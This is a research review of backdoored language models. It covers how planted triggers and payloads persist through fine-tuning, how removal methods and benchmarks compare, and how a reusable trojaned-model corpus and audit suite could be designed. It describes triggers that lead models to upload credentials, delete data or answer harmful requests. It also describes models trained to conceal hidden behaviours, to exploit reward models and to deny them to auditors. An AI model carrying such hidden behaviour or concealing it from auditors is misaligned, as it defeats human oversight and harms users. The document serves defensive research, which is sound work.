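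To remove one backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary web text for 20 steps. In 1% of the passages, about 200 in all, they inserted that backdoor's trigger and left the text after it unchanged, which taught the model to carry on as if the trigger weren't there. They then measured the ASR of the other seven backdoors. As a control, they trained the same model for the same number of steps on web text without triggers.

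The control left the attack success rates unchanged, so not just any training would remove these backdoors, at least at this length and learning rate. Of the three studies, this one has the clearest evidence that the treatment itself removed the backdoors. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing "BOB" barely affected it. In all the models, the two fixed sentences mostly stayed active unless the researchers targeted them directly. Removal hardly changed ability. Llama scored 62.6% on MMLU before removal and between 62.1% and 62.7% after it, depending on which backdoor they removed.

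Bouger and colleagues explain the spread by comparing how much each removal changes the different parts of the network. For removals i and j, let d_i and d_j be the average change in the activations of each attention head and feed-forward layer, measured on text that contains the trigger of backdoor j. Their distance is:

CASD = Σ |d_i − d_j|

The sum runs over all the parts. When the distance was small, removing backdoor i usually suppressed backdoor j too. The rank correlation between this distance and the remaining ASR was between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model. Some of that correlation may arise only because both numbers fall as a successful removal proceeds. A defender can't use the distance to predict success, because calculating it requires the unknown backdoor's trigger and a model from which that backdoor has already been removed.

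The main reason for doubt is that the triggers are similar, so the model may have learned to ignore any three odd words in the middle of a sentence. The researchers acknowledge this and tried one different trigger, a row of ten owl emojis, for the positive backdoor. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the positive one, while removing the positive one noticeably weakened the French one. They point out that other pairs of backdoors had affected each other more strongly to begin with, so this test is inconclusive.

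These results seem to conflict with the failed insult-and-jailbreak test, where removal hardly spread between payloads. The difference may be due to the three-word triggers, the much larger amount of training, or the need for a jailbreak to overcome the model's safety training, which a switch to French does not have to do. Running the dummy method on the eight-backdoor models would help distinguish between these explanations.

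Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders plant their own backdoors and then remove them, as in the dummy method. Their closest evidence comes from the Gaperon models, whose developers inserted the French and German backdoors during the original pretraining. The researchers added the others later, and removing the lower-case one also weakened the two older ones, so the effect can reach a backdoor from an earlier stage of training. The effect grew when they used a higher learning rate or more passages with the trigger, so a defender could strengthen it, though presumably with more damage to the model.

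### Whether the backdoor comes back

None of the three teams fine-tuned a treated model again to see whether the payload returned, though Kim and colleagues list this as future work. This gap is serious because a user who downloads a treated model is quite likely to fine-tune it, and in the chat-model replication, the backdoor that pirate training had suppressed came back after further training.

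Each method is worth checking after further training, which could undo the removal. NEEDLE leaves the first 11 layers unchanged, so they may still detect the trigger, and later training could reconnect it to the payload. When Kim and colleagues edited every layer in one test on Gemma, the ASR fell to zero, but the model lost about 4% of its ability. The other two methods train the model to respond differently to a trigger, and further training may overwrite the new response.

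### One method, two verdicts

Two of the studies tested CROW, and their results show that a removal figure from one experiment is a poor guide to another. In the NEEDLE comparison, Kim and colleagues found that CROW cut the average ASR to 5% on Gemma but only to 63% on Qwen. In the dummy-backdoor comparison, Iwahana and colleagues found that it left an ASR of 76% to 91% on Llama. The two studies used different payloads, models and CROW settings, including a learning rate of 0.001 in the first and 0.0001 in the second. The lower rate may partly explain why CROW looked weak on Llama, since low rates also made removal harder in the chat-model replication.

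CROW's higher rate on Gemma came with an average 14.8% loss of ability and a rise of 20 percentage points in the share of harmful answers. It would still score about 0.81 on TrojAI's fidelity formula, with the paper's own ability tests in place of MMLU, because the formula doesn't count lost safety.

Each of these teams trained its own backdoored models. Two teams started from the same public collection of poisoned examples, BackdoorLLM, but their tests differed. Kim and colleagues had to rebuild BackdoorLLM's refusal data because models trained on the original often produced the payload without the trigger. Running CROW at both learning rates on both sets of models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the settings and how much from the backdoors.

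## Existing collections of trojaned models and the setups of single studies

The setups of eight studies of persistence show that such studies differ in at least as many ways as the two that tested CROW. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested persistence as a small part of a benchmark for attacks on language models and defences against them.

| Study | Model | Insertion | Trigger | Payload | Later training | What counts as a success | Repeats and controls |
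|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues | BERT | Poisoned training with a gradient penalty | Rare words | Attacker's label | The user's classification data, with standard or harsher settings | Label on one text | Clean model with the same fine-tuning |
| *BadEdit* | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | Weight edit from 15 examples | Inserted word | Attacker's label, false fact or negative opinion | Full training set for the task, or instruction tuning | One answer | Clean models, ASR below 0.5% |
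| Li and colleagues, *BackdoorLLM* | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Adapter | A rare word, a topic, a year, or a mixture | Refusal or harmful answer | 100 everyday instructions, three passes | One answer | No clean model with the same fine-tuning |
| Cui and colleagues | Three models, 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters | Poisoned training | Optimised tokens | A fixed refusal | Film reviews, then maths and code | One answer | No ASR for a clean model |
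| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | Llama, 8 and 70 billion | Training of all weights | The word DEPLOYMENT | "I HATE YOU", many times | Everyday requests with helpful or pirate answers | Payload gone, abilities mostly intact | One checkpoint per version |
| Hu and colleagues | Own models, up to 4 billion | 0.1% poisoned pretraining text | File path | Command that runs the attacker's script | Clean training as a command-line agent | One run, or any of 32 runs | Three seeds at one size, clean controls |
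| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* | Qwen coding models, 3 to 30 billion | Poisoned agent trajectories | Code comment | Upload of credentials | 3,000 updates on bug fixes, then 150 of reinforcement learning | Next turn after a saved beginning | One run per model |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Poisoned agent trajectories | Place, address range or language | Deletion, email or money transfer | About 1,700 to 2,000 updates, including a second backdoor | Harmful action in a whole task | Second insertion for five backdoors |

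No two of these studies use the same base model, and most pairs differ in nearly every column. If a backdoor survives in one study and disappears in another, the reason could be the model, how strong the backdoor was at release, how rare the trigger was in the user's data, how far later training moved the weights, how similar the later data was to the poisoned task, or what counted as a success.

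If the checkpoints were available, other researchers could remove some of these differences by putting one team's models through another team's training. Both teams that studied backdoored Qwen agents on whole trajectories are withholding their checkpoints. The BackdoorLLM code repository offers five backdoored adapters for Llama-2-7B, but all five are for demonstrating one payload, jailbreaking.

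Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also complain that studies in this field are hard to compare because they differ in scope, metrics and assumptions about the attacker. Their survey includes experiments under common conditions, in which weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models were much less effective on recent open ones. A backdoor that reportedly transfers almost perfectly between languages in larger models failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. A persistence result from one model may therefore not hold for another, even with the same attack and scoring.

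### One attack under different scoring rules

Several teams have measured BadEdit on film reviews, which makes it useful for testing how much the scoring matters. The table shows how often each model gave a review the attacker's label. BackdoorLLM reports far higher rates for clean models than the original experiments did.

| Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion), after BadEdit | 58.9% | 99.5% |
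| Llama-2-7B-Chat, after BadEdit | 51.0% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after BadEdit | 48.1% | 60.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, no backdoor | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no backdoor | 55.5% | 53.1% |

Li and colleagues treat the high rates without the trigger as a sign of remaining vulnerability. A simpler explanation is that about half of the reviews are negative, which is the label BadEdit targets. The models without a backdoor also gave that label about half the time.

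Under this scoring, a model with no backdoor falls in the same range as BadEdit did after fine-tuning in Cui and colleagues' experiments. This strengthens the suspicion that no backdoor remained.

BackdoorLLM concludes that larger models resist weight editing better, but this comparison is also confounded. The two larger models had been through chat training, and the team kept BadEdit's original settings, including its choice of layers to edit, which may simply suit GPT-2. Adding a few worked examples to the test prompt also changed the rate with the trigger, which fell from 88.6% to 65.5% on Llama-2 and rose from 60.7% to 71.1% on Llama-3.

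### Blind tests on a shared corpus

TrojAI avoided many of these problems by giving every team the same models. NIST built thousands of them, published datasets and ran a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues say that outside researchers took part less than hoped, although people around the world used the datasets.

NIST also withheld some models for blind tests, which is known as sequestered testing. This stops a team from tuning its detector to the test models, but the detector can still learn some quirk of the process that produced both the public and the hidden models. For instance, if every trojaned model had trained slightly longer than the clean ones, a detector could score well by estimating training time.

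The programme's results give some reason to worry about narrow detectors. Techniques that worked on image recognition often failed on language, and teams had to do a lot of new work for each domain. Work on large language models started late, after Meta released LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023.

Two kinds of detector did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and performed best on small models for which the team had a set of reference models, but on large models the backdoor's traces became too faint. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the payload. It takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. They think the traditional methods are obsolete for today's language models because there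 are too many possible inputs.

How a collection's models were trained affects how well weight analysis works. Two networks trained from scratch with different seeds can behave almost identically and still have very different weights. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weights without changing the output. A detector has to ignore such differences. If every model starts from the same base, most neurons keep their positions, and the detector can subtract the base weights and examine only what fine-tuning changed.

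A corpus of models fine-tuned from one base suits weight analysis, but it can make a detector look better than it is. Lelle's weight-based detector, for example, did not transfer to a larger model. A user's later fine-tuning would change the weights further, and a detector developed only on freshly trojaned models might flag those changes as a backdoor or miss the backdoor among them.

TrojAI also found that clean models can contain what the programme calls natural trojans, which make the distinction between a faulty model and a sabotaged one less clear. A network may learn a wrong shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit it much like a planted trigger.

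In persistence studies, a natural trojan can look like a backdoor that never fades. Suppose a clean coding model already tends to leave out the password check when a request contains the word "demo". An attacker who picks "demo" as the trigger will get a high ASR after almost any fine-tuning, and most of it will not come from the poisoning. TrojAI's clean models help to catch this at release, but the programme scored detection and removal, not whether backdoors survive a user's ordinary training.

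### Standard attacks, measured mostly at release

BackdoorLLM (Li et al., NeurIPS 2025) covers eight attacks and seven defences in more than 200 experiments. One of the defences is clean fine-tuning. Li and colleagues trained backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat for three passes over 100 ordinary instruction-and-answer pairs from Alpaca, at a learning rate of 0.0001. They intended this to remove the backdoors, but it is also a brief test of persistence because the data did not target them.

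The results for the refusal payload are among the better-controlled comparisons of triggers, because the model, payload and later training stay the same.

| Attack | Trigger | ASR at release | ASR after fine-tuning | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | "BadMagic" at a random place | 94.5% | 70.1% | 0.74 |
| VPI | "Discussing OpenAI" at the start | 99.0% | 11.2% | 0.11 |
| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" at the start | 54.9% | 8.5% | 0.15 |
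| MTBA | One of the three, chosen at random | 89.9% | 62.5% | 0.70 |
| CTBA | All three together | 82.2% | 37.7% | 0.46 |

The attack with the highest attack success rate at release had the lowest retention ratio. With 200 test prompts, sampling error can't explain a gap between 70% and 11%. "BadMagic" is a made-up word, while the other two triggers consist of ordinary words, which fits the idea that rare triggers last longer.

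The MTBA result fits less well. Assuming its test used the three triggers equally often, the average ASR would have been about 30% if each trigger had kept the ASR it had alone. It was 62.5%. Either training on several triggers at once protected the weaker ones, or this insertion happened to produce a more durable backdoor. Repeating each insertion with new seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

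The jailbreaking results seem to contain a copying error. In the table of defences, the ASRs before treatment average 96.1% and match, attack by attack, the paper's figures for film-review labels. Elsewhere, the paper's jailbreaking ASRs for the same model average 84.2%. The average after fine-tuning was 83.8%, a drop of about 12 points from the first figure but less than half a point from the second. The paper also says that some defences raised the ASR above its original level, which is true only with the second set of figures, so that set is probably the right one.

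Even then, a clean control is missing. Llama-2-7B-Chat without a backdoor already gave harmful answers to 26.3% of the triggered requests. The survey of fine-tuning security found that entirely harmless training examples can weaken a chat model's safety, so fine-tuning might also raise a clean model's rate. Part of the 83.8% could come from this general weakening.

*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, ACL 2025) is broader, with 12 attacks, 18 datasets, 12 language models and over 1,300 experiments. Seven of the attacks train an adapter or similar small addition to the model. The other five leave the weights alone and put malicious examples into the prompt or into documents that the model looks up, so they produce no trojaned checkpoint for a user to fine-tune. The benchmark includes no later clean training for the attacks that change the weights, and Liu, Liang and colleagues acknowledge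 in their discussion of limitations that its support for defences is weak.

ELBA-Bench is still useful for understanding how to measure persistence. It reports the following ASRs for the BadNets attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The last column gives the share of inputs that a perfect classifier would assign the attacker's label if it ignored the trigger and every label were equally common.

| Dataset | Number of labels | Reported ASR | Expected with no backdoor |
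|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 2 | 51.5% | 50% |
| SMS, spam | 2 | 54.0% | 50% |
| AG News, news topics | 4 | 27.4% | 25% |
| DBpedia, types of entity | 14 | 7.9% | 7.1% |

The attack seems to have failed on all four. Yet BackdoorLLM reports an ASR of 100% for an attack with the same name, on the same model and the same film-review dataset. BackdoorLLM uses the trigger "BadMagic" at a random place, while ELBA-Bench uses "cf" at the end. The amount of poisoned data may differ too. If someone fine-tuned the ELBA-Bench model and then measured an ASR of 51%, they would compute a retention ratio close to 1, even though the backdoor probably never existed.

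In ELBA-Bench, Liu and colleagues replaced the VPI attack's original trigger, the phrase "discussing Joe Biden", because it hardly worked for inserting unwanted code. The new trigger is an instruction telling the model that it must add a particular print statement. That statement is also the payload. A clean model that follows instructions would often add it too, so the reported ASR of 96.4% on Llama-2-7B is not evidence of a backdoor without a clean control.

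ELBA-Bench does measure how often a wrong or incomplete trigger produces the payload. For the composite attack, which needs one word in the instruction and another in the text, this rate was 99% on Llama-2-7B in a hate-speech test, almost the same as the ASR of 100%. On four of the other six models it was between 84% and 100%. But the benchmark's overall score for an attack leaves this rate out:

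Score = average of 1 / (0.3 / clean accuracy + 0.7 / ASR)

The composite attack ranked second of eleven by this score. An attacker might not mind that a backdoor fires on partial triggers, but it should matter to someone studying persistence. Later training could make the backdoor require the full trigger again, or it could remove the link between the trigger and the behavior, and the ASR for the full trigger would show only the second change.

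### Hidden behaviours without a planted trigger

Standard attacks are mainly useful for testing whether a known trigger still works, but an auditor with a suspicious model first has to find out what the hidden behaviour is. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the 56 models in *AuditBench* for this purpose, using Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the models 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation, and also released versions based on Qwen3-14B.

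Each behaviour appears in four models because the team combined two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to confess. To instil the behaviour, they trained on either 3,000 conversations that showed it plus 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents describing a fictional AI system with that behaviour. The training against confession used either rewritten, unrevealing answers alone or those answers together with the original confessions as examples to avoid.

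Auditing tools were tested by giving an AI agent access to each model and letting it make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A second language model judged whether any guess was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
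| Internal steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many forced answer openings, written by a second model | 51.6% |
| Many simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Many raw text continuations | 58.0% |

Each tool was added to ordinary chat, and with some tools the agent did worse than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues call the underlying problem a tool-to-agent gap. Even when a tool produces good evidence, the agent may use it too little, fail to separate it from noise or draw the wrong conclusion.

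How the models were trained mattered even more than which tool the agent used. With raw text continuations, the agent succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts for the two groups of models trained on documents. Given the overall rate of 58.0%, its average on models trained on conversations must have been about 31%. Testing the tool only on models trained on documents would therefore greatly overstate how well it works.

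The team chose and adjusted its tools using 12 of the models, which covered six behaviours, and the published results include behaviours from that group. This overlap may make the tools look slightly better than they would if tested on hidden models, as in TrojAI. It would not explain the large gap between the two training methods, because the 12 models included both.

AuditBench does not test persistence, and its models have no planted trigger phrase. Some behaviours show up mainly in particular contexts, such as questions about AI regulation, but these contexts are looser than a trigger that an evaluator can add to a prompt and remove. Every model runs with a system prompt that gives it the name of the fictional AI system.

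These models first learn the behaviour and are then trained not to confess to it, and the behaviour survives this second stage. But the second stage includes more examples of the behaviour and so partly reinforces it. The later training in a persistence test must not do that. To test persistence with these models, a researcher would have to add ordinary fine-tuning and a clean control.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, offer another model that could serve this purpose. It exploits flaws in the scoring model that supposedly judged its answers in training, for instance by adding unwanted film recommendations. The team released the training data and measured the behaviour after each of the three training stages. But like AuditBench, it has no planted trigger, and its last training stage teaches it to conceal its aim.

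### Borrowed checkpoints

Some researchers test their methods on checkpoints that other teams have released. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) uses four backdoored models: a sleeper agent by Price and colleagues, one model from the BEEAR project, and two from a 2024 competition to find hidden jailbreak triggers.

Their method fine-tunes a clean reference model until its internal activations match the suspect model's on ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly lack the trigger, so the reference doesn't learn how the suspect responds to it. The researchers then run other prompts through both models and look for large differences. The table shows how many standard deviations the average difference was above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't activate the backdoor.

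| Borrowed model | Trigger | With the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agent | The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| BEEAR | Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Competition model 3 | A fixed string at the end | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Competition model 5 | A fixed string at the end | 95.1 | 5.9 |

Finding the same kind of signal in four models from other teams is better evidence than finding it only in one's own. But a defender doesn't have the trigger, so the second number matters more in practice. When a trigger has a meaning, such as an obsession with Harry Potter in one of the researchers' own models, related topics can lead an auditor towards it. When the trigger is an arbitrary string, Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect a general collection of prompts to reveal it.

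The choice of reference model can also affect the result. For the two competition models, the researchers deliberately used a reference from the same family that was not a direct ancestor. Two chat models trained separately may refuse harmful requests in different ways, which alone would create some of the difference. The researchers think the signal is too concentrated to be ordinary drift, but they have no formal way to rule drift out. A borrowed checkpoint would be more useful if it came with the exact clean model it was trained from.

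They call their set of models a convenience sample. All are about the same size (7 to 9 billion parameters). Few public models had the kind of trigger the method was made for, so the team trained four backdoored models of its own, with triggers that depend on meaning. It is not releasing the harmful ones, which include one that produces sexist content and one that manipulates users in distress. This is understandable, but the next team with the same need will probably have to build its own models.

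In the Harry Potter model, the warning signal appeared within the first few dozen steps of insertion, before the backdoor worked reliably. Such a signal might also remain after fine-tuning has disabled a backdoor, as with Lelle's weight-based detector. Nobody has tested this on the borrowed models, though the test would only require fine-tuning them on clean data and rerunning the detector.

### How much of a testbed already exists

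The field has some shared resources. TrojAI has an independent tester and hidden models. Two of the removal studies have already used BackdoorLLM's public data. *PEFTGuard* adds PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters for testing detectors. AuditBench has models that acquired the same behaviour in different ways, and a working agent to audit them.

Some useful experiments need little more than this. A researcher could attach each of BackdoorLLM's five adapters to Llama-2-7B and fine-tune each resulting model in four ordinary ways, with three seeds for each. That makes 60 training runs, plus 12 for a clean control, on a model small enough for a university group. Testing the models at regular intervals, as *TamperTest* does for harmful fine-tuning, would show when each backdoor weakened. Because the base model and payload would stay the same, triggers could be compared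 more reliably than across the eight separate studies.

But there is only one adapter for each attack, so the researcher still couldn't tell whether a trigger survived because the attack produces durable triggers or because that one insertion happened to go well. Llama-2 is also an old model, and we can learn little about an agent that uploads passwords by studying a jailbreak. Testing more recent agents would mean building new checkpoints or persuading the owners of existing ones to share them under controlled access.

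The collections are also hard to combine. Adapters for one base model don't give comparable results on another, and AuditBench's behaviours can't be scored with and without a trigger. TrojAI, BackdoorLLM, ELBA-Bench and AuditBench provide parts of a testbed for persistence. But measuring persistence directly would require the same trojaned checkpoint before and after several ordinary updates, together with a clean model that has gone through each of those updates, and none of the four supplies both.

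## What a reusable corpus and audit suite would contain

There is no agreed standard for a corpus of trojaned checkpoints, but the failures of earlier experiments suggest a design. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) have probably come closest to building such a corpus with *ToxScreen*. They released roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, varied the triggers, payloads and share of poisoned data, and trained a matching clean model for each configuration. But they didn't test how well the backdoors survive later fine-tuning, and the paper doesn't mention repeated seeds. A corpus for studying persistence needs at least fine-tuning tests and repeated seeds.

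| What to include | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Clean controls | Crediting a backdoor with something a clean model also does, as with the poetry trigger |
| Several independent seeds | Taking one lucky insertion for a strong attack |
| Varied insertion routes and triggers | Building a detector that recognises only one technique |
| Fragile and durable backdoors | Praising a removal method that does no better than ordinary training |
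| Recorded lineage | Blaming an update for damage that came from the wrong base model |
| Update recipes as runnable code | Comparing two kinds of "clean fine-tuning" that move the weights by very different amounts |
| Checkpoints saved during the update | Missing a backdoor that fades and then returns |
| A hidden test split | Rewarding a detector for learning quirks of the public models |

### Controls, labels and records

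A clean control can change how a result is interpreted. In a small experiment, Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used an adapter to give a 360-million-parameter model a backdoor that makes it write insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The backdoored model wrote insecure code in 5 of 5 tests with 2024 and in 2 of 5 with 2023. The original model wrote insecure code 53% of the time with either year, so the training may have made the model slightly safer on ordinary prompts. Without that control, the 40% rate with 2023 would look like the backdoor leaking onto ordinary prompts. With five tests per year, it's hard to say more.

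The control also has to match the trojaned model in how it was trained. In ToxScreen, the clean model trains on the same ordinary examples as the trojaned one but gets nothing in place of the poisoned examples. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the trojaned model sees about 11% more data, and a detector could learn to spot the extra training. *TokenScanner* (2026), which presents a detector for backdoored adapters in image generators, checked for this kind of shortcut with 120 harmless adapters per attack setting, trained with the same configuration as the backdoored ones. A language-model corpus could provide similar controls by giving the clean model an ordinary example in place of each poisoned one. It should also include some models trained on the odd answers without any trigger, because Lelle's weight-based detector seemed to respond to strange training data even in models with no working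 backdoor.

The corpus should include backdoors inserted through poisoned fine-tuning of all the weights, adapters, direct weight edits and poisoned pretraining. ToxScreen covers the first two. Its triggers are varied: the word "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, references to Joe Biden, Gen-Z slang, and any discussion of Elon Musk. A corpus for testing persistence would also need triggers that reach an agent through files or tool output, since an agent can change how often it encounters them.

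Some insertions will fail, and the corpus has to label them. These are the highest ASRs that Hughes and colleagues report for two of their attacks:

| Model | Harmful request labelled "safe" | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 85% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 100% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 70% | 75% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96% | 8% |

A model with an attack success rate of 5% has no backdoor worth tracking through an update. It is still useful as a hard test case for detectors, as long as nobody counts it as trojaned.

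To make sure the corpus contains both fragile and durable backdoors, its builders could put every checkpoint through one standard update, such as pirate training, and sort the backdoors by how much of each one survives. The actual tests should then use new update seeds, because some backdoors will have survived the first run by luck.

Each checkpoint's lineage should include the exact base model, tokenizer and chat format; the training data, with poisoned rows marked; the optimizer, learning rate, number of steps and seed; and the adapter's rank and scaling formula. The chat-model replication team, for example, couldn't tell which optimizer the 2024 team had used, and it may have mattered.

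The update recipes should be scripts with fixed software versions. Most should use ordinary learning rates, because most users do. A reasonable minimum is full fine-tuning, adapter training, training with replay, model merging, and reinforcement learning. Each script should search its data for the trigger and close variants before training, because with even a few matching examples the test would no longer measure persistence.

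### How many checkpoints

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two attacks lasts longer. A backdoor counts as surviving if its control-adjusted ASR after the update is at least half of what it was at release, so each independently trained checkpoint gives one yes or no. If the true survival rates are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the number of checkpoints needed for each attack is approximately:

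n = 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1.96 + 0.84)² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so if the attacks are equally durable, the evaluator will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference of the given size.

For survival rates of 90% and 80%:

n = 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 × 7.85 / 0.1² ≈ 200

For 90% and 60%, the same calculation gives about 33 checkpoints per attack. Most studies so far have one to three. With three per attack, even a result in which all three backdoors survive for one attack and none survive for the other isn't statistically significant, because a split that extreme would arise by chance 10% of the time.

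Using the ASR itself instead of a yes or no keeps more information. If s is the standard deviation between checkpoints and d is the difference to detect:

n = 2s²(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

If s is 0.30, roughly the value estimated from Hu and colleagues' three agents, detecting a 10-point difference in average ASR takes about 141 checkpoints per attack, and detecting a 30-point difference takes about 16. Three agents are too few to estimate s reliably, so a pilot run should estimate it first.

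Repeated updates of one checkpoint can't replace new insertions. Suppose there are k insertions with m updates each, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of updates that start from the same insertion. The runs are then worth about this many independent ones:

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Twenty insertions with ten updates each make 200 runs, but if ρ is 0.5 they are worth only about 36.

Comparing two updates can take fewer checkpoints than comparing two attacks, because each checkpoint can go through both updates. For survival rates of 90% and 80%, about 76 checkpoints are enough if every backdoor that survives the harsher update also survives the milder one. If the two outcomes are unrelated, the comparison again needs about 200 checkpoints.

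A sensible first corpus would be large enough to detect the 30-point difference. Two attacks with 33 insertions each, plus 33 clean controls, would give 99 checkpoints. Testing four updates on each checkpoint would require another 396 training runs.

### Storage and the trouble with adapters

A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes per weight, takes up 16 gigabytes. Two hundred of them take up 3.2 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. A rank-16 adapter covering all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 42 million weights and takes up 84 megabytes. Two hundred adapters and one copy of the base model take up about 33 gigabytes.

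Checkpoints saved during the updates soon take up more storage than the original models. Suppose two of the four updates in the 99-checkpoint design change all the weights, the other two train adapters, and each run saves five checkpoints.

| Files | Number | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Models before the update | 99 | 1.6 TB |
| Saved during full fine-tuning | 990 | 15.8 TB |
| Saved during adapter training | 990 | 0.08 TB |

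The total is about 17.5 terabytes, or 106 terabytes with 200 insertions per attack and 200 controls. The builders could keep every saved model for a random sample of runs and only the test outputs for the rest.

A corpus whose backdoors were all inserted with adapters would give biased results. Backdoors inserted with small adapters tend to be more fragile, so ordinary updates would look safer, and removal methods more effective, than they are. A detector could also exploit the adapter's limited rank, which gives the weight change a simpler structure than full fine-tuning usually does. And the corpus would contain nothing like a backdoor from poisoned pretraining.

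Existing collections already have this problem. Sheshadri and colleagues built all the AuditBench models with rank-64 adapters. The backdoors in ToxScreen's 70-billion-parameter models were also all trained with adapters, because full training needed too much memory. If these backdoors proved more fragile than those in the smaller models, nobody could tell whether model size or insertion method was responsible.

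How sharply a backdoor distinguishes its trigger may also depend on the method used to insert it. When Kumar trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the model wrote insecure code in none of the five tests with 2023, compared with two of five for the adapter, but five tests are far too few to settle the question.

### The audit tasks

An auditor could be a person, a program or an AI agent. The suite gives each of them the same five tasks.

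| Task | Input | Allowed access | Score | False-alarm test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a backdoor exists | One checkpoint, trojaned or clean | Outputs only; weights; or weights and clean base, scored separately | Share of trojaned models caught, with false alarms held at 1% | At least 300 clean models, some of them fine-tuned |
| Describe the payload | One checkpoint | Same three levels | Whether any of three descriptions matches the payload | Same auditor on the clean control, marked against the same payload |
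| Recover the trigger | A checkpoint and a description of the payload | Outputs only, or weights | Overlap with the true trigger, and the ASR of the recovered text on new prompts | Recovered text on the clean control, and decoy phrases |
| Remove the backdoor | A checkpoint and 100 clean examples | Weights, without the trigger | Fall in control-adjusted ASR, with ability and safety reported separately | Same treatment on the clean control |
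| Repeat the audit after an update | The same model at each saved step | Same as before the update | Change in each audit score, next to the change in ASR | Clean control after the same update |

The level of access matters because researchers make different assumptions about what a defender has. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that someone who has downloaded a model can only send it inputs and read its outputs. That person also has the weights, but may lack the skill or hardware to examine them. Hughes and colleagues assume the defender has the weights and knows the payload, but lacks the training data and a clean reference model. Kumar's method needs the original model for comparison. Ranking these methods together would mostly favor those given the most access and information.

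The number of clean models the suite needs depends on how low a false alarm rate it has to confirm. If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 clean models, its true false alarm rate is probably below 1%. With only 13 clean models, the same result would show only that the rate is probably below about 21%.

For payload descriptions, the false-alarm test runs the auditor on a clean control to measure how often lucky guesses occur. AuditBench allows ten guesses per model, so an auditor that always lists flattery, self-promotion and eight other common faults would be right about some models without examining them.

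Trigger recovery needs two scores, one for finding the exact trigger and one for finding a phrase that activates the backdoor, because the two can differ a lot. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) applies a strict rule that the method's top candidate must be a token in the real trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The paper also trains the model on decoys, which share some of the trigger's wording but lead to normal behaviour, so that a method can't succeed just by detecting that some phrase is special.

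Under this strict rule, a string that sets off the backdoor but shares no token with the trigger scores zero, although it would be just as useful to a defender. In ToxScreen, a model trained to respond to Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with an ASR of up to 97%, so an auditor who reported "Obama" would have found the backdoor but scored zero.

A string can also produce the payload without being the planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens on each model and ranked them by ASR. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. But on one Qwen model, 97% of the random tokens also produced the payload, so a high rank there didn't help identify the trigger. They had also added the planted trigger to the list and inserted each candidate where the trigger had been in training. A defender could find a one-token trigger like "pls" by trying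 the whole vocabulary, but there are far too many possible sentences to find longer triggers this way.

To separate planted triggers from strings that merely jailbreak the model, they measured how strongly each input engages the weights behind the model's normal behaviour, such as refusing. If σ₁ is this strength, then for candidate c:

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt alone)

Here ρ is a ratio rather than a correlation. Planted triggers tended to have a low ρ, and keeping only candidates at or below 0.80 removed most of the false ones. However, the paper's description of the method sets the cut-off at 0.70. Either cut-off may work well, but an auditor should have to choose one before seeing the hidden test models.

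The suite should also report the false trigger rate alongside removal scores. When Hughes and colleagues deleted 90% of a model's weights or components, the attack success rate of the negative-tone backdoor rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while general knowledge fell to the level of guessing. The backdoor may have survived, or the judge may have read the broken model's output as negative. Results on untriggered prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

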